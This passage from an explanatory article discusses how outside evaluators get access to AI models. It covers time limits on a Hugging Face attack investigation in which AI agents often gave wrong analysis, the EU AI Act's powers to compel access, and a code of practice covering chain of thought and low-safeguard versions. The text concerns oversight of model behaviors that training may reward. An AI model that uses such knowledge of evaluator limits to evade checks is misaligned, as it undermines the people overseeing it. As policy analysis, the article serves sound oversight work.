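Outside evaluators may be as short of time as they are of access. Mother Jones reports that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face attack had a total of six days on site. There was so much material that the team gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results often missed key details or were wrong. A team given every rollout from a large training run would have the same problem on a larger scale.

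The November assessments have not yet produced comparable findings. Apollo gave no start date, and four months from the announcement would be mid-March 2027.

### What European law adds

All the arrangements described so far depend on a company's consent. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission some power to compel access. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the technical documentation the Act prescribes, and any further information needed to judge whether the provider is complying. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating an EU-wide risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

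Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses access up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The article on evaluations doesn't mention checkpoints or rollouts. The Commission could argue that they count as necessary information or appropriate technical means, but a company might contest this. The request also has to serve one of the purposes in the Act. Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use this power, so a university group or a non-profit can't demand access under it.

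Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. They may skip this if a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. They also promise to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. METR had roughly this access for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator with such access can test what a finished model does, but she still needs the developer's agreement or an appointment from the Commission to find out when a behavior began or whether training rewarded it.
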